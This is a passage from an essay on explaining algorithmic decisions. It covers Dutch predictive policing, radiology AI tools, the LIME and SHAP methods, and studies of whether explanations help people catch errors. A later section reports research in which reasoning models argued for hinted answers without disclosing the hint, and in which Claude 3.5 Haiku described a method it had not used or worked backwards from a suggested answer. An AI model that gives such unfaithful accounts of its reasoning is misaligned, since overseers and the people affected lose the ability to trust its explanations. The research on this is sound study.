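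While the officers were still interpreting CAS, the station won a national award for the largest fall in burglaries, 47 per cent in a year, and managers gave much of the credit to the algorithm, with little basis. Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva suggest that criminals may have been moving to cybercrime, and the station with the largest fall probably also had some luck. The officers were already deleting and rewriting predictions by then, so even if using the predictions did reduce burglaries, the officers' local knowledge could have been the reason.

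One of the single slides recommended testing drivers for alcohol and drugs at certain places on weekend nights. Suppose a driver asks why the police are testing people on his street. The patrol officer refers him to her manager, who believes the advice came from CAS, and the data scientists can only describe a model that nobody used. The intelligence officers could give the real reason, and it would be quite a good one, since anyone with access to their spreadsheet could check the counts. Replacing opaque forecasts with a readable analysis might well have made these decisions more transparent, but the officers lost that advantage by hiding what they had done.

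### Could anyone have read the model?

CAS was a logistic regression, the same readable method as the French benefits model. But according to the study, it was opaque in practice, even to the data scientists, because the computer rebuilt it every week from a very large data set and produced so many forecasts. These reasons hardly explain why nobody could inspect an individual forecast, though they do explain why nobody could inspect them all.

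Fred's question is a good test, because the answer was a matter of arithmetic. In a logistic regression, adding an amount to the total of the weighted variables multiplies the odds of a crime by e raised to that amount. Suppose that, compared with an average square, the 28 crime variables for a red square add 1.6 to the total and the 19 population variables add 0.3 (these numbers are invented):

crime history: e^1.6 ≈ 5.0

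population: e^0.3 ≈ 1.35

Past crime then multiplies the odds by five, while the population variables raise them by only about a third. Fred would have known to suggest patrols. Someone could have found Wendy's top three just by sorting the 47 contributions by size.

Some of the variables in this breakdown overlap, like the days since the last burglary and the number of burglaries in the past fortnight, and the computer may divide the weight between them rather arbitrarily. Adding up the whole group, as above, reduces this problem. The breakdown also explains only the forecast, so even if expensive houses raise the predicted odds, burglars may be going there for some other reason. But the officers could at least have used it to discard explanations that had nothing to do with why the square was red.

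Waardenburg, Huysman and Sergeeva describe the barrier between the officers and the model as impassable and attribute it to the nature of machine learning, but much of their evidence points to the organisation. The data scientists worked in another building, met the intelligence officers about twice a year, and believed their method probably went beyond human reasoning. The researchers call the algorithm relatively simple and acknowledge that the separation between departments hindered contact. A little programming and some willingness to listen would probably have given the officers most of what they asked for. That would have been much harder with a neural network, the kind of software the American radiologists were using.

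### Three radiology departments

Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022), in *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, studied 40 radiologists at a teaching hospital they call Urbanside, documenting more than 1,000 cases in over 500 hours of observation. Three departments used software based on neural networks, one to find signs of lung cancer, one to find breast cancer and one to estimate the maturity of children's bones. All three tools had done well in published tests, and none gave reasons for its results. In each department, the radiologist formed an opinion before looking at the tool's result. The radiologist and the tool disagreed in most cases, which left the doctors less certain than before.

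A CT scan consists of many thin X-ray slices through the body. Lung specialists search these slices for nodules, small white spots that may be cancer, but healthy blood vessels and bits of bone can look much the same. The software drew a circle around each spot it classified as a nodule. If it circled something the doctor had passed over, she went back and scrolled through the neighbouring slices. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a vessel, whereas one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. She could also change the contrast, measure the spot and look for it in older scans. One doctor examined each of three circled spots that he had not marked himself, then accepted two and rejected the other. Another quickly dismissed two circles because they marked normal parts of bones.

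Lebovitz and colleagues call this checking "AI interrogation practices", meaning the things experts do to relate a tool's claims to their own knowledge. The term is slightly misleading, because the doctors were interrogating the scan and learned nothing about the software, including why it circled one spot and not another. They could manage without knowing this because each circle marked a supposed nodule, and the scan contained most of the evidence for whether one was there. The doctors valued the tool highly. One called it "mission-critical". Another, when it was out of order, put a case aside in the hope that it would come back, and finished the report without it only reluctantly.

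The breast specialists had a similar tool, which marked suspicious areas on a mammogram, but they usually glanced at the marks and dismissed them. They had over 100 patients a day and less than three minutes for each. The tool marked many harmless calcium deposits, and after years of this they had concluded that checking was not worth the effort. They worried about missing something, but they agonised more over whether a spot they had already found was cancer. To decide that, they weighed its shape, edges and density, earlier images, and the patient's genes and family history, and the tool's marks added no information about any of these. One doctor complained that the tool "just points an area out and leaves you to figure it out".

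A missing mark helped the doctors even less. If the tool did not mark an area that worried a doctor, she had nothing further to examine, and she would not cancel a biopsy because the mark was missing. In one case, a doctor recalled a patient because of a spot that the tool had not marked, and a week later a colleague judged the spot benign. Following the tool might have spared the patient the extra tests, although only her later health could show whether the tool was right.

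The children's radiologists had the easiest task but the fewest ways to check the result. They estimate a child's bone age by comparing an X-ray of the hand with a textbook that has one standard picture for each year of age. The tool gave ages such as 11 years 8 months, more precise than the textbook allows, and its answer was already in the draft report when the doctor opened the case. One doctor estimated a boy's bone age at between eight and nine, then saw that the tool put it close to ten. She checked the X-ray and textbook again, found nothing new, and kept her estimate. She did not know which bones had led the tool to its figure, so she did not know where to look more closely. A method for highlighting the relevant parts of the X-ray existed for this algorithm, but the hospital had not implemented it.

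In published studies, this tool had agreed with specialists on whether a child's bone age was normal in over 95 per cent of cases. That is compatible with frequent disagreement at Urbanside, because two estimates can differ by a year and both be within the normal range. Many of the disagreements may therefore not have affected the child's treatment.

Lebovitz and colleagues call it "engaged augmentation" when doctors work a tool's results into their own judgement, and unengaged augmentation when they accept or ignore the results without much thought. They consider the unengaged kind close to automation. That is true of a doctor who accepts whatever the tool produces, but the breast and bone specialists mostly ignored it, so their decisions were about as human as before the hospital bought it. An inspector who checked only whether doctors opened the result before signing their reports would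 not have learned whether they used it, and would have thought all three departments worked in the same way.

The study did not measure whether the lung specialists' diagnoses became more accurate. Lebovitz and colleagues warn that doctors who routinely change their judgments to match a tool's output may, over time, reproduce its errors and biases.

### What staff can check in a single case

The lung specialists knew no more about how their software worked than the intelligence officers knew about CAS, and perhaps less, since the officers had a list of variables. But a doctor can test a circle on a scan without knowing how the software arrived at it, because the circle concerns something that is there now. Police files can't confirm a red square in advance, because it concerns a burglary that may happen later.

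Waiting until Thursday hardly helps an officer judge the forecast. Suppose that a burglary occurs in 2 per cent of red squares in a given week and in 0.2 per cent of other squares (again, invented figures). The forecast is then very informative, because the risk in a red square is ten times as high. Yet an officer who watches one red square for a week will see no burglary 98 times out of 100. She cannot tell whether the forecast was wrong, whether it was right and this was one of the 98, or whether her patrol car frightened the burglar off. A patrol officer in the Dutch study described what he had to report at the end of a shift: "we've been there and we didn't see anything". Headquarters could compare 1,000 red squares with 1,000 others and would expect about 20 burglaries against 2, though patrols would make the result less clear. The officer at the station, who had to explain this week's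 square to her manager, could not make that comparison.

Having the evidence is not enough either. The bone-age readers had the same X-ray as the tool, but the tool gave them only one figure for the whole hand. The lung specialists' tool was more useful, partly because it pointed them to a specific place they might have overlooked.

A benefits caseworker with a fraud score is somewhere in between. Overpayment is a matter of past fact, and a claimant's payslips may show whether it happened. But a score of 87 applies to the whole file, as the bone age applies to the whole hand, so she has to search for the entry that matters. She will probably find something, as the intelligence officers found the rehabilitation centre. If the software pointed to one month's income declaration, she could compare it with that month's payslip. She still wouldn't know why the software had picked that month, but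 she could give the claimant a reason that he could check and dispute.

Her office also differs from the lung department, where the specialists searched the entire scan before they saw any circles, so the software could only add to what a doctor had examined. In an office that investigates only the highest scores, nobody opens the other files, however carefully the caseworker checks the ones she gets.

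### Showing clinicians where to look

A small team at a Norwegian hospital found a simple way to direct experts to the evidence. *Clinicians don't know what explanations they need* (Sporsem, Finserås and Strümke, 2025) describes the team's work on software to predict cerebral palsy, a lasting disorder of movement and posture, from a three-minute video of a baby. Researchers had spent years trying to explain the model's inner workings, but nothing they produced satisfied the clinicians. The team then showed the clinicians a prediction with no explanation, to see what they would ask.

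Hanne, a physiotherapist, and two colleagues examined the first baby and were slightly worried, but the model put the risk of cerebral palsy at 1 per cent. "The machine isn't worried at all," Hanne said, and asked to see what the model had seen in the video. For the second baby, the developers added a graph of the predicted risk in each five-second stretch. The overall risk was 8 per cent, and the graph showed some signs of cerebral palsy in the last 30 seconds. Hanne and a colleague studied that part and pointed out a clenched fist and the position of a foot. "Now I can compare what I see with what the model sees," she said.

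The graph showed the clinician when the predicted risk was higher, but not whether the model had responded to the fist. She and her colleague supplied that explanation themselves, much as the intelligence officers did with the student houses. But to a specialist, a clenched fist is evidence about the child whatever the model reacted to, and another clinician can watch the same 30 seconds and disagree. Student houses are much weaker evidence that someone will commit a burglary on Thursday between noon and four.

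This evidence is limited to two babies and three clinicians, and the developers were looking for what would make clinicians trust the model. The clinicians had also decided on further treatment before they saw either output, so the graph did not influence that decision. Nobody could yet say who was right, because even highly skilled clinicians can seldom diagnose cerebral palsy with confidence before a child is seven months old. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice* (2026) followed a team and clinicians working on such a system for 18 months and similarly concluded that clinicians trusted it when they could evaluate its predictions against their own assessments.

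*Unlocking the black box* (Hassan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) draws on 28 interviews and observations with clinicians in Norway and Egypt, using scenarios in which a prediction conflicted with the clinician's judgement. When the system was opaque, the clinicians used interrogation practices like those at Urbanside. When they received explanations, they questioned the predictions more, which is encouraging because explanations might have stopped them from asking questions. They also trusted the system more and were readier to revise their own judgement, but this does not show that the revised judgements were better. Clinicians discussing a scenario with a researcher also probably have more time to ask questions than a breast specialist with three minutes for each patient.

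*The Black Box and the Physician* examines decision-support systems for cancer and multiple sclerosis, comparing legal thinking about explainability with the concerns of medical professionals. The professionals cared far more about what data developers had used to train the system and how they had validated it than about its internal logic. That makes sense for people who can examine the patient themselves, because they most need to know how often the software is wrong and for whom. The intelligence officers had no patient to examine, which may be why they kept asking about the logic.

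### Explaining to the person affected

Some staff have to explain an output on the spot to the person it affects. In *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers for Shucle, a South Korean service in which passengers share a vehicle and software decides the route and the order of stops. When the software adds a detour, passengers ask the driver why. The drivers have little training in the system's logic and little access to it, so they work out an answer from experience. One tells passengers that somebody else has joined the ride, another says that routes change because people are sharing, and a third says that this is the most efficient route overall.

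These answers may often be true, and they are probably good enough for a ten-minute detour. But drivers have strong reasons to give an answer even if it isn't true. Passengers may blame a driver who gives no convincing explanation, and their ratings count towards the driver's evaluation. One driver said he apologised "like I'm the one who's late". Some drivers take shortcuts, let passengers out near the official stop, or speed to make up for a delay. The system's logs may record that they left the route but not why.

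Sohn and colleagues point out that when drivers smooth things over, the company does not learn where its software disappoints people. Similarly, the Dutch data scientists believed that the intelligence officers were making the predictions meaningful to the police, but the officers had largely stopped using them.

People who explain an opaque system can also gain power over those who rely on the explanation. *Constructing Algorithmic Authority* (2025) draws on nine months of fieldwork and 44 interviews about Chinese agencies that manage live-streamers. The agencies tell streamers how the platform's algorithm works and use these explanations to manage them. Many streamers, including women from rural areas with little formal education, have few other reliable sources, so they can come to accept the agency's version as knowledge. If an agency told a streamer that the algorithm favours longer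 broadcasts, the agency would profit from her extra hours, and she could not easily check the claim.

The Dutch intelligence officers began as clerks who were unsure what their new job was, and they worked hard to understand the predictions before they gave up on them. They do not seem to have set out to gain influence, but they came to steer police patrols, largely because their managers believed the officers understood CAS.

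## Can software explanations supply what the person lacks?

The Dutch intelligence officers wanted the top three reasons behind each red square. Programmers can produce such a list for almost any model by running a second program, which leaves the model unchanged and returns a few facts that supposedly explain one output. A caseworker can use an accurate list to learn why her claimant scored 87 and weigh that reason against the file, but an inaccurate list gives her a ready-made rationalisation.

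### Fitting a simple model around one case

One widely used method, LIME, comes from Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*. It works on any model that a computer can query, even if nobody outside the company has seen the code. Applied to a benefits file, it would take four steps:

1. The program makes many altered copies of the file, each with some entries removed at random.
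2. It runs the original model on every copy and records the scores.
3. It gives the most weight to the copies that most resemble the real file.
4. It fits a simple formula, using only a handful of entries, that reproduces those scores as closely as possible.

The weights in the simple formula are the explanation. If f is the original model, x the file and g a candidate formula, LIME looks for the g that makes this sum smallest:

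L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g)

L measures how much g differs from f on the altered copies, πₓ gives more weight to copies close to x, and Ω increases with the complexity of g. The program therefore gives up some accuracy for a formula a person can read.

Ribeiro and colleagues aim for local fidelity, meaning the explanation closely matches the model on files similar to this one. A formula with local fidelity can still be badly wrong about other claimants. Local fidelity may also be impossible to achieve, because no formula that adds up weights will fit if the score changes abruptly even among very similar files. Ribeiro and colleagues point out that the program can estimate the error and show it to the user. A caseworker would need that estimate next to the list of reasons.

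LIME can be very useful to developers. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a program to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It got 94 per cent of its test cases right, so the test result alone gave no reason to suspect a problem. LIME showed that the program relied on words like "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were about atheism.

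A claimant wants to know what would change the result, which is hard to work out from a weighted list. In *Local Rule-Based Explanations of Black Box Decision Systems*, Guidotti, Pedreschi and colleagues (2018) instead fit a small decision tree to the system's decisions on similar cases and read rules from it. Their example is a 22-year-old without a job or a car who asks to borrow 10,000. According to the rules, the system refuses people aged 25 or under who have no job and want more than 5,000. It would lend to him if he were over 25 and asked for 5,000 or less, or if he had a clerk's job and a car. These rules are much more useful to a claimant than a weighted list. But they describe the small tree, so someone should run the original system on the altered application before promising him a loan.

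### Dividing the score among the facts

Another family of methods, called feature attribution, divides an output among the facts that went into it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced the best known of these methods, SHAP. It is based on a formula that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's earnings among its members.

Imagine adding the facts in a file one at a time and noting how much the score changes at each step. The change may depend on the order, so the method averages over every possible order. If F is the set of all facts and v(S) is the score when the model has only the facts in S, then fact i receives

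φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (|F| − |S| − 1)! / |F|! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that leaves out i. The shares always add up to the difference between this person's score and a reference score, usually the average. With two facts there are only two orders, and each counts for half.

This works perfectly for some models. If a model adds up weighted variables that are independent of one another, each variable's share is its weight times the difference between its value and its average. The same calculation, applied to the weighted sum inside a logistic regression, would have answered the Dutch officers' question.

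Problems arise when facts matter in combination. Suppose one fraud model scores a claimant 100 if his file shows both a recent change of address and a gap in employment, and 0 otherwise. Another model gives 50 points for each. A claimant with both scores 100 on either model, and the reference, a claimant with neither, scores 0.

In the first model, the address adds nothing if it comes first and 100 if it comes second:

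address: ½ × (0 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 0) = 50

In the second model, it adds 50 in either order:

address: ½ × (50 − 0) + ½ × (100 − 50) = 50

The employment gap also receives 50 in both models. The caseworker therefore gets the same explanation for both, which attributes half of the result to the address and half to the gap.

Now the claimant proves that the change of address was a clerical error. Once the office corrects the entry, his score falls to 0 on the first model and to 50 on the second. If the office investigates everyone with 40 points or more, the correction spares him an investigation under the first model but not under the second. A third model, which gives 100 points for either entry, would also produce a half-and-half explanation, but his score would stay at 100 after the correction.

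| Model | Score with both entries | Explanation | Score after correcting the address |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needs both entries | 100 | 50 and 50 | 0 |
| Adds 50 for each | 100 | 50 and 50 | 50 |
| Needs either entry | 100 | 50 and 50 | 100 |

The programs made no mistake in any of these rows. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*, show that the method splits the credit evenly whenever only the full set of facts produces a score. Even when a model uses a single fact, a positive share does not mean that increasing that fact would raise the score. Their example is the model f(x) = 2 − (x − 1)², for people whose average x is 0. Someone with x = 1 gets the highest possible score of 2, and the method credits all of it to x. A person who took this as advice to increase x would lower the score.

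LIME would also give the two entries equal weights in each of the first two models. If it used all four combinations of the entries and weighted them equally, its best-fitting formula for the first model would be −25, plus 50 for the address, plus 50 for the gap. That formula gives 75 for a claimant whose real score is 100, and 25 after the correction, when the real score is 0. For the second model the formula fits exactly. The caseworker could therefore tell the models apart by the fidelity figure, though not by the reasons, provided that someone shows her the figure and she knows what it means.

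More detailed attributions can report joint effects separately. *InstaSHAP* (2025) describes how the ordinary Shapley value divides the joint effect of a group of facts evenly among them. The interaction values in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values* (2026) can instead assign that effect to the group. In their most complete form, they would assign the first model's 100 points to the pair and nothing to either entry alone, which is exactly what the caseworker needs to know. But a full list of joint effects for Rotterdam's model would be as unreadable as the model itself, because its 315 variables form 49,455 pairs and its trees could combine up to nine questions.

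### Asking the model again

For the man with the wrong address, there is a much simpler solution. The caseworker can correct the entry and run the model again.

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) gives this approach some mathematical support. It covers methods that, like SHAP, are both complete and linear. Complete means that the shares add up to the output minus the average output, and linear means that a model without joint effects gets the same shares as its separate parts. The paper proves that, for models as flexible as an ordinary neural network, a user who has only such an attribution cannot count on predicting better than random guessing how the output would respond to a change in one fact. This is because many different models share the same attribution but react to the change in opposite ways. Even a share of zero doesn't guarantee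 that the fact is irrelevant.

The theorem is about what a user can guarantee across all models of that kind, so attributions may still often be informative about particular models. It does not cover simple additive models, and it assumes that the facts can take more than a few values, although the address example shows the same problem with yes-or-no entries. Bilodeau and colleagues found similar failures in experiments on eight standard datasets. They recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model many times to find out.

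A caseworker who queries the model learns only about the changes she thinks to try. If the claimant's score depends on a combination that nobody suspects, she could try many changes without finding it. Some queries also describe people who could not exist, such as a claimant with no children who receives a supplement for three, and the model was not trained on such people. Still, by rerunning the model with a given correction, she can find out for certain how it changes the score. She can report that result without understanding the model, and the claimant can act on it.

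Another problem with attribution is that many programs mix entries from different files, creating records of people who could not exist. Kumar and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers built models that discriminated against real people but not against these artificial ones, so the explanations looked fair. A vendor could hide discrimination in the same way.

An explanation method chosen in good faith can also mislead an auditor. Suppose a model gives 50 points for being a single parent, and the file also records a supplement that all single parents and nobody else receive. One common version of the Shapley method would credit 25 points each to single parenthood and the supplement, even if the model never used the supplement. An auditor who looked only at the line for single parents would see half the real effect. Kumar and colleagues warn that two fairness audits of the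 same model could disagree for this reason.

Different explanation methods also often disagree about the same output. *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging* (2026), a review for radiologists, advises against settling such disagreements by picking the explanation that fits one's own view. It distinguishes a plausible explanation, which agrees with what a clinician expects, from a faithful one, which reflects what the model computed. A heatmap that highlights a tumour is plausible whether or not the software used the tumour, so a doctor cannot tell by looking at the heatmap whether it is faithful.

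### Building a model people can read

Rudin thinks agencies should avoid these difficulties by using readable models for serious decisions. Her central argument is that an explanation of an unreadable model cannot be completely faithful, because if it were, the agency could use it instead of the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90 per cent of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the user does not know which.

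That argument applies to an explanation of the whole model. An explanation of one case can be perfectly accurate without replacing the model, as the rerun of the corrected file was. But her point about the remaining tenth is hard to answer. The caseworker has to write to a particular claimant, and she can't tell from an average fidelity of 90 per cent whether the explanation in his letter is one of the wrong ones.

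Rudin adds that two models can agree on almost every output for different reasons. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, the American risk tool, and found that the fitted model depended on race. Since race is correlated with age and criminal history in the data, a formula using race could closely match the scores of a tool that never used it. Rudin considers it entirely possible that COMPAS does not use race beyond those correlations. This would not make its effects fair, but a defendant who challenged it for using race might be objecting to something it does not do.

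Readable models also make it easier to notice what is missing. COMPAS does not take account of how serious the current charge is, and judges are supposed to add that themselves. Rudin suspects that many of them don't know this. Simpler models leave less room for clerical errors too. If staff mistype 1 per cent of the 130 or so entries that COMPAS needs, the chance that a form contains at least one error is

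1 − 0.99¹³⁰ ≈ 0.73

With a three-entry model, the chance would be about 3 per cent.

Rudin disputes the common objection that readable models are less accurate. Lundberg and Lee, for example, started from the premise that complex models often achieve the highest accuracy on large modern datasets, and so wanted a way to explain them. In Rudin's work on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the various methods differed by at most 1 per cent on a fixed set of data. Being able to read the results helped her team find errors in the data and false assumptions about how it had arisen, and correcting those improved the predictions much more than changing the method did.

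More recent comparisons support her view for data in tables. *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, a 2025 study by Sven Kruschel and colleagues, compared seven kinds of readable additive model with seven common machine-learning methods on 20 such datasets. These additive models fit a separate curve for each variable and add up the results, so a person can inspect every curve. After 68,500 training runs, Kruschel's team found no strict trade-off. The question is less settled for medical images. According to the review for radiologists, researchers increasingly contest the trade-off there too, but many of the tools in use are still unreadable networks with explanations added afterwards.

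Readability alone does not make people good at catching errors. Kumar and colleagues cite an experiment by Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and others in which participants predicted the outputs of a clear model with few variables better than those of an opaque one. Yet they were worse at noticing when the clear model made a large mistake, apparently because they had too much information to take in. The experiment gives reason not to assume that a caseworker will supervise a readable model better. It does not undermine the case for publishing such models, since a claimant's lawyer can spend days on a formula that a caseworker sees for a minute.

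### Do explanations help people catch wrong outputs?

Sarah Jabbour and colleagues published the best-known test, a medical study, in JAMA in 2023. The University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* summarises it. The researchers gave 457 American hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest X-rays, and asked them to judge whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was the cause. Each clinician saw two cases without software and six with a model's predictions, three from an ordinary model and three from one the researchers had deliberately biased.

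One biased model, for example, rated pneumonia as very likely in any patient aged 80 or over. Another linked heart failure to being overweight, according to Axios' *AI guardrails can fall short in health care* (2023). Half the clinicians also saw a heatmap showing which parts of the X-ray the prediction depended on. For the biased models, the heatmap marked irrelevant areas such as bones or body fat.

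| | Accuracy without a heatmap | Accuracy with a heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| No software | 73.0% | – |
| Ordinary model | 75.9% | 77.4% |
| Biased model | 61.7% | 63.9% |

The biased models lowered clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points, and the heatmaps restored only about two of those points. The true effect of the heatmaps could have ranged from a loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The study therefore rules out a full recovery, but a useful partial one remains possible. The University of Michigan reports that in one case some clinicians diagnosed pneumonia in a patient who did not have it, even though the heatmap clearly marked features outside the lungs.

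Jabbour's interpretation was that a clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. A coloured patch over a bone shows where the model's prediction came from, but the clinician has to infer that bone density stands for age, that the model has used age as a shortcut, and that she should ignore its advice. The lung specialists at Urbanside had an easier task, because a circle on a scan showed them a spot they could examine for themselves.

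In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, an experiment from November 2026, Mishra, Holstein and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with help from software that was right 75 per cent of the time. They measured separately how often people followed correct advice and how often they overrode wrong advice, which overall accuracy combines. Participants who saw written explanations followed correct advice in 74.6 per cent of cases, compared with 69.9 per cent for those who saw none. But they overrode wrong advice in only 37.7 per cent of cases, compared with 40.0 per cent without explanations.

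In a set of 100 cars, the advice would be right for 75 and wrong for 25. On these figures, people would treat it correctly about 62 times without explanations and 65 times with them:

without: 75 × 0.699 + 25 × 0.400 ≈ 62

with: 75 × 0.746 + 25 × 0.377 ≈ 65

The explanations made people slightly more accurate by making them more likely to follow the advice. Someone who followed all the advice without reading anything would have been right 75 times. An agency that measured only accuracy might conclude that its staff had become better supervisors, when they had become a little worse at rejecting wrong advice, which is what it needed them to do.

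Mishra and colleagues also showed some participants two separate assessments of the car, one based on its photographs and the other on its specifications. People followed the advice more often when the two agreed, although the researchers had arranged the cases so that agreement was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Disagreement between the assessments did not change people's decisions.

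Several other experiments had similar results. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered 37.0 per cent of questions correctly on their own, 49.8 per cent after seeing the software's answer and 48.8 per cent after also seeing an explanation. With the explanation, their confidence rose but their accuracy did not. *Don't be Fooled* (2024), an experiment with 160 people, found that even when the advice was correct, wrong explanations taught participants faulty ways of reasoning, which they still used once the software was gone.

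*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) is the broadest recent summary and pools results from 27 articles. In comparisons covering 4,589 participants, people with software and explanations did better on average than people with no help. Explanations added only a small gain over the software's output alone, in comparisons covering 7,706 participants. The type of explanation made no significant difference. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger benefits.

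That last finding matters when reading the more favourable reviews. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* found better diagnosis in 23 of 34 studies, but rated only eight of all the studies it reviewed, about 16 per cent, as having a low risk of bias. In one of those eight, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5 to 87.7 per cent with the software's prediction. Adding a heatmap raised it to 88.5 per cent, but that further gain was too small to distinguish from chance. Of the 13 studies of clinicians' performance in *Factors Influencing the Effectiveness of AI-Assisted Decision-Making in Medicine*, five found that explanations helped, six found no effect and two found harm.

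In some studies, explanations improved people's judgements. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy*, 76 skin specialists judged possible cancers with help from software. Their balanced accuracy, which averages the rates of correct judgements for cancerous and harmless spots, rose from 79.9 per cent with predictions alone to 82.7 per cent with explanations designed to resemble a dermatologist's. With the explanations, 34 specialists improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. *Investigating the role of AI explanations in lay individuals' comprehension* reports one case in which even explanations of wrong predictions helped. People reading radiology reports who had themselves been wrong moved towards the right answer when they saw the reasoning behind the software's mistake.

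The successes are probably related to whether people can check what the explanation points to. Mishra and colleagues cite earlier research suggesting that being able to check predicts reliance better than the explanation itself does. A dermatologist can look at the edge of a mole, but a caseworker who reads "household composition: +12" has no comparable way to check it, since the file may show who lives in the household without showing why that should suggest fraud.

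### Reasons that a language model writes

A language model can replace the list of weights with a paragraph of prose. This makes the explanation easier to read, which adds to the risk that people will accept it uncritically. According to *Adjust for Trust* (2025), earlier studies found that people tend to believe long, plausible written explanations without closely checking their accuracy or logic. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) tested written explanations that varied in persuasiveness. The explanations appeared to make people rely more on the software's predictions, but did not make their decisions meaningfully more accurate on average. Fewer people outperformed the software when the explanations were persuasive than when they were neutral or absent.

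In that experiment the language model explained a prediction, but in other systems a single model both recommends a decision and writes the reasons for it. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this text looks like a record of how they reached the answer. Researchers can check whether it is one by applying the dependence test to the model and seeing whether the written reasoning mentions whatever changed the answer.

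*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, a 2025 paper by Yanda Chen and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, tested whether models disclose what changed their answers. The researchers gave two models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favoured a particular answer. When the hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25 per cent of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39 per cent. In the rest, the models argued for the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. These arguments were longer on average than those that disclosed it, so a caseworker should not take length as a sign that an explanation includes what influenced the answer.

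A different test from the same year gave much lower rates. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, Iván Arcuschin and colleagues asked models pairs of opposite questions, such as whether one place is south of another and whether the second is south of the first. Some models answered yes to both and gave a sensible-looking argument for each answer. The rate of such contradictions ranged from 13 per cent for GPT-4o mini to 0.04 per cent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned at length.

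Claude 3.7 Sonnet did badly on one test and almost perfectly on the other, so a single faithfulness score would be misleading. The first test planted an influence that the model had reason to leave out of its explanation, while the second only looked for contradictions that arose on their own. A benefits office has more reason to worry about unmentioned influences, because its files are full of details that ought not to matter, such as a claimant's name or the tone of a caseworker's note. Companies have since replaced all these models, so the percentages are weak evidence about what an office would buy today. But an office could run the same test on any model it is considering, using its own old files.

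Interpretability researchers, who study the computations inside a model, can sometimes compare its written reasons with those computations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, another 2025 paper from Anthropic, Jack Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One set of internal steps estimated the size of the answer, while another worked out its last digit. When they asked the model how it had done the sum, it described the method taught in schools, adding the units and carrying the one. The answer was correct and the explanation justified it, but the model had not used that method.

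In another example, the user suggested an answer to a calculation that the model could not do. The researchers traced how the model worked backwards from that answer to find an intermediate figure that would lead to it, although its written steps looked like an ordinary calculation. They detected this rationalisation, in the strict sense of the word, by examining the model's internal computation instead of asking it to explain its answer.

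Lindsey and colleagues estimated that the technique gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried. It substitutes a more readable model that imitates the original, so its explanations, too, may not match the original. They tested their accounts by altering the internal steps and checking whether the answer changed as predicted, which is stronger evidence than a plausible diagram. But this took specialists with full access to the model. A caseworker couldn't do it for a claimant's letter, and an office that rents a model from a vendor usually couldn't either.

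### Signing the machine's reasons

In an essay for AUSPUBLAW, the legal scholar Frank Pasquale describes an official who signs reasons that a language model has drafted. Nevada's employment department planned to use a Google service to help decide unemployment benefit appeals. The software would read the hearing transcript and the evidence, recommend whether to approve, deny or modify the claim, and supply its own analysis. A human referee would review the document and, if she agreed, sign and issue it. The department hoped to cut the time for a ruling from three hours to five minutes.

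If those five minutes include the referee's review, she can read perhaps 1,200 words in that time, while an hour of speech comes to about 9,000 words. She could check whether the draft makes sense, but mostly not whether it matches what people said at the hearing. Pasquale reports that a wrong ruling may then be hard to undo, because the Nevada court that hears further appeals cannot substitute its own judgment for the referee's.

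Defenders of the plan might compare the software to a law clerk who drafts opinions for a judge. Pasquale rejects the comparison for two reasons. The first is that a clerk applies legal reasoning to a world she has experienced, whereas the software merely predicts the next word. This is the weaker argument, because it gives us little basis for judging the quality of the draft, and software that predicts words can now produce sound proofs of difficult theorems. A clerk with experience of the world can still write a bad draft when tired, and a claimant can lose because of it.

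Pasquale's other argument holds however good the drafts become. Some laws require the official to think about the case personally. His main example is *Tickner v Chapman*, an Australian case about a minister who had to consider objections to a development on land that some Aboriginal women regarded as sacred. The minister relied on a summary of the objections. One judge held that he had to "apply his own mind to the issues", and another that a summary would give him only someone else's view of them. Even an accurate summary would not have been enough, because the law required the minister's own judgment.

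By that standard, a referee can honestly sign a draft she did not write if she has read the evidence, reached her own view and found that the draft expresses it. If she signs because the draft reads well, perhaps nobody acted on the reasons it gives, since the recommendation may have depended on something the model left out.

Pasquale admits that it is hard to tell afterwards whether an official really considered the losing side's arguments. He discusses the law professor Adam Samaha's proposal for "thoughtfulness audits". Samaha himself doubts that anyone could define rubber-stamping precisely enough to check for it, or that those with the power to order such audits would want them. Pasquale also does not expect a minister to read every page of the submissions, which ran to more than 700 pages in one immigration case. He would require the minister's personal attention only for the core arguments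 and the points that might decide the matter.

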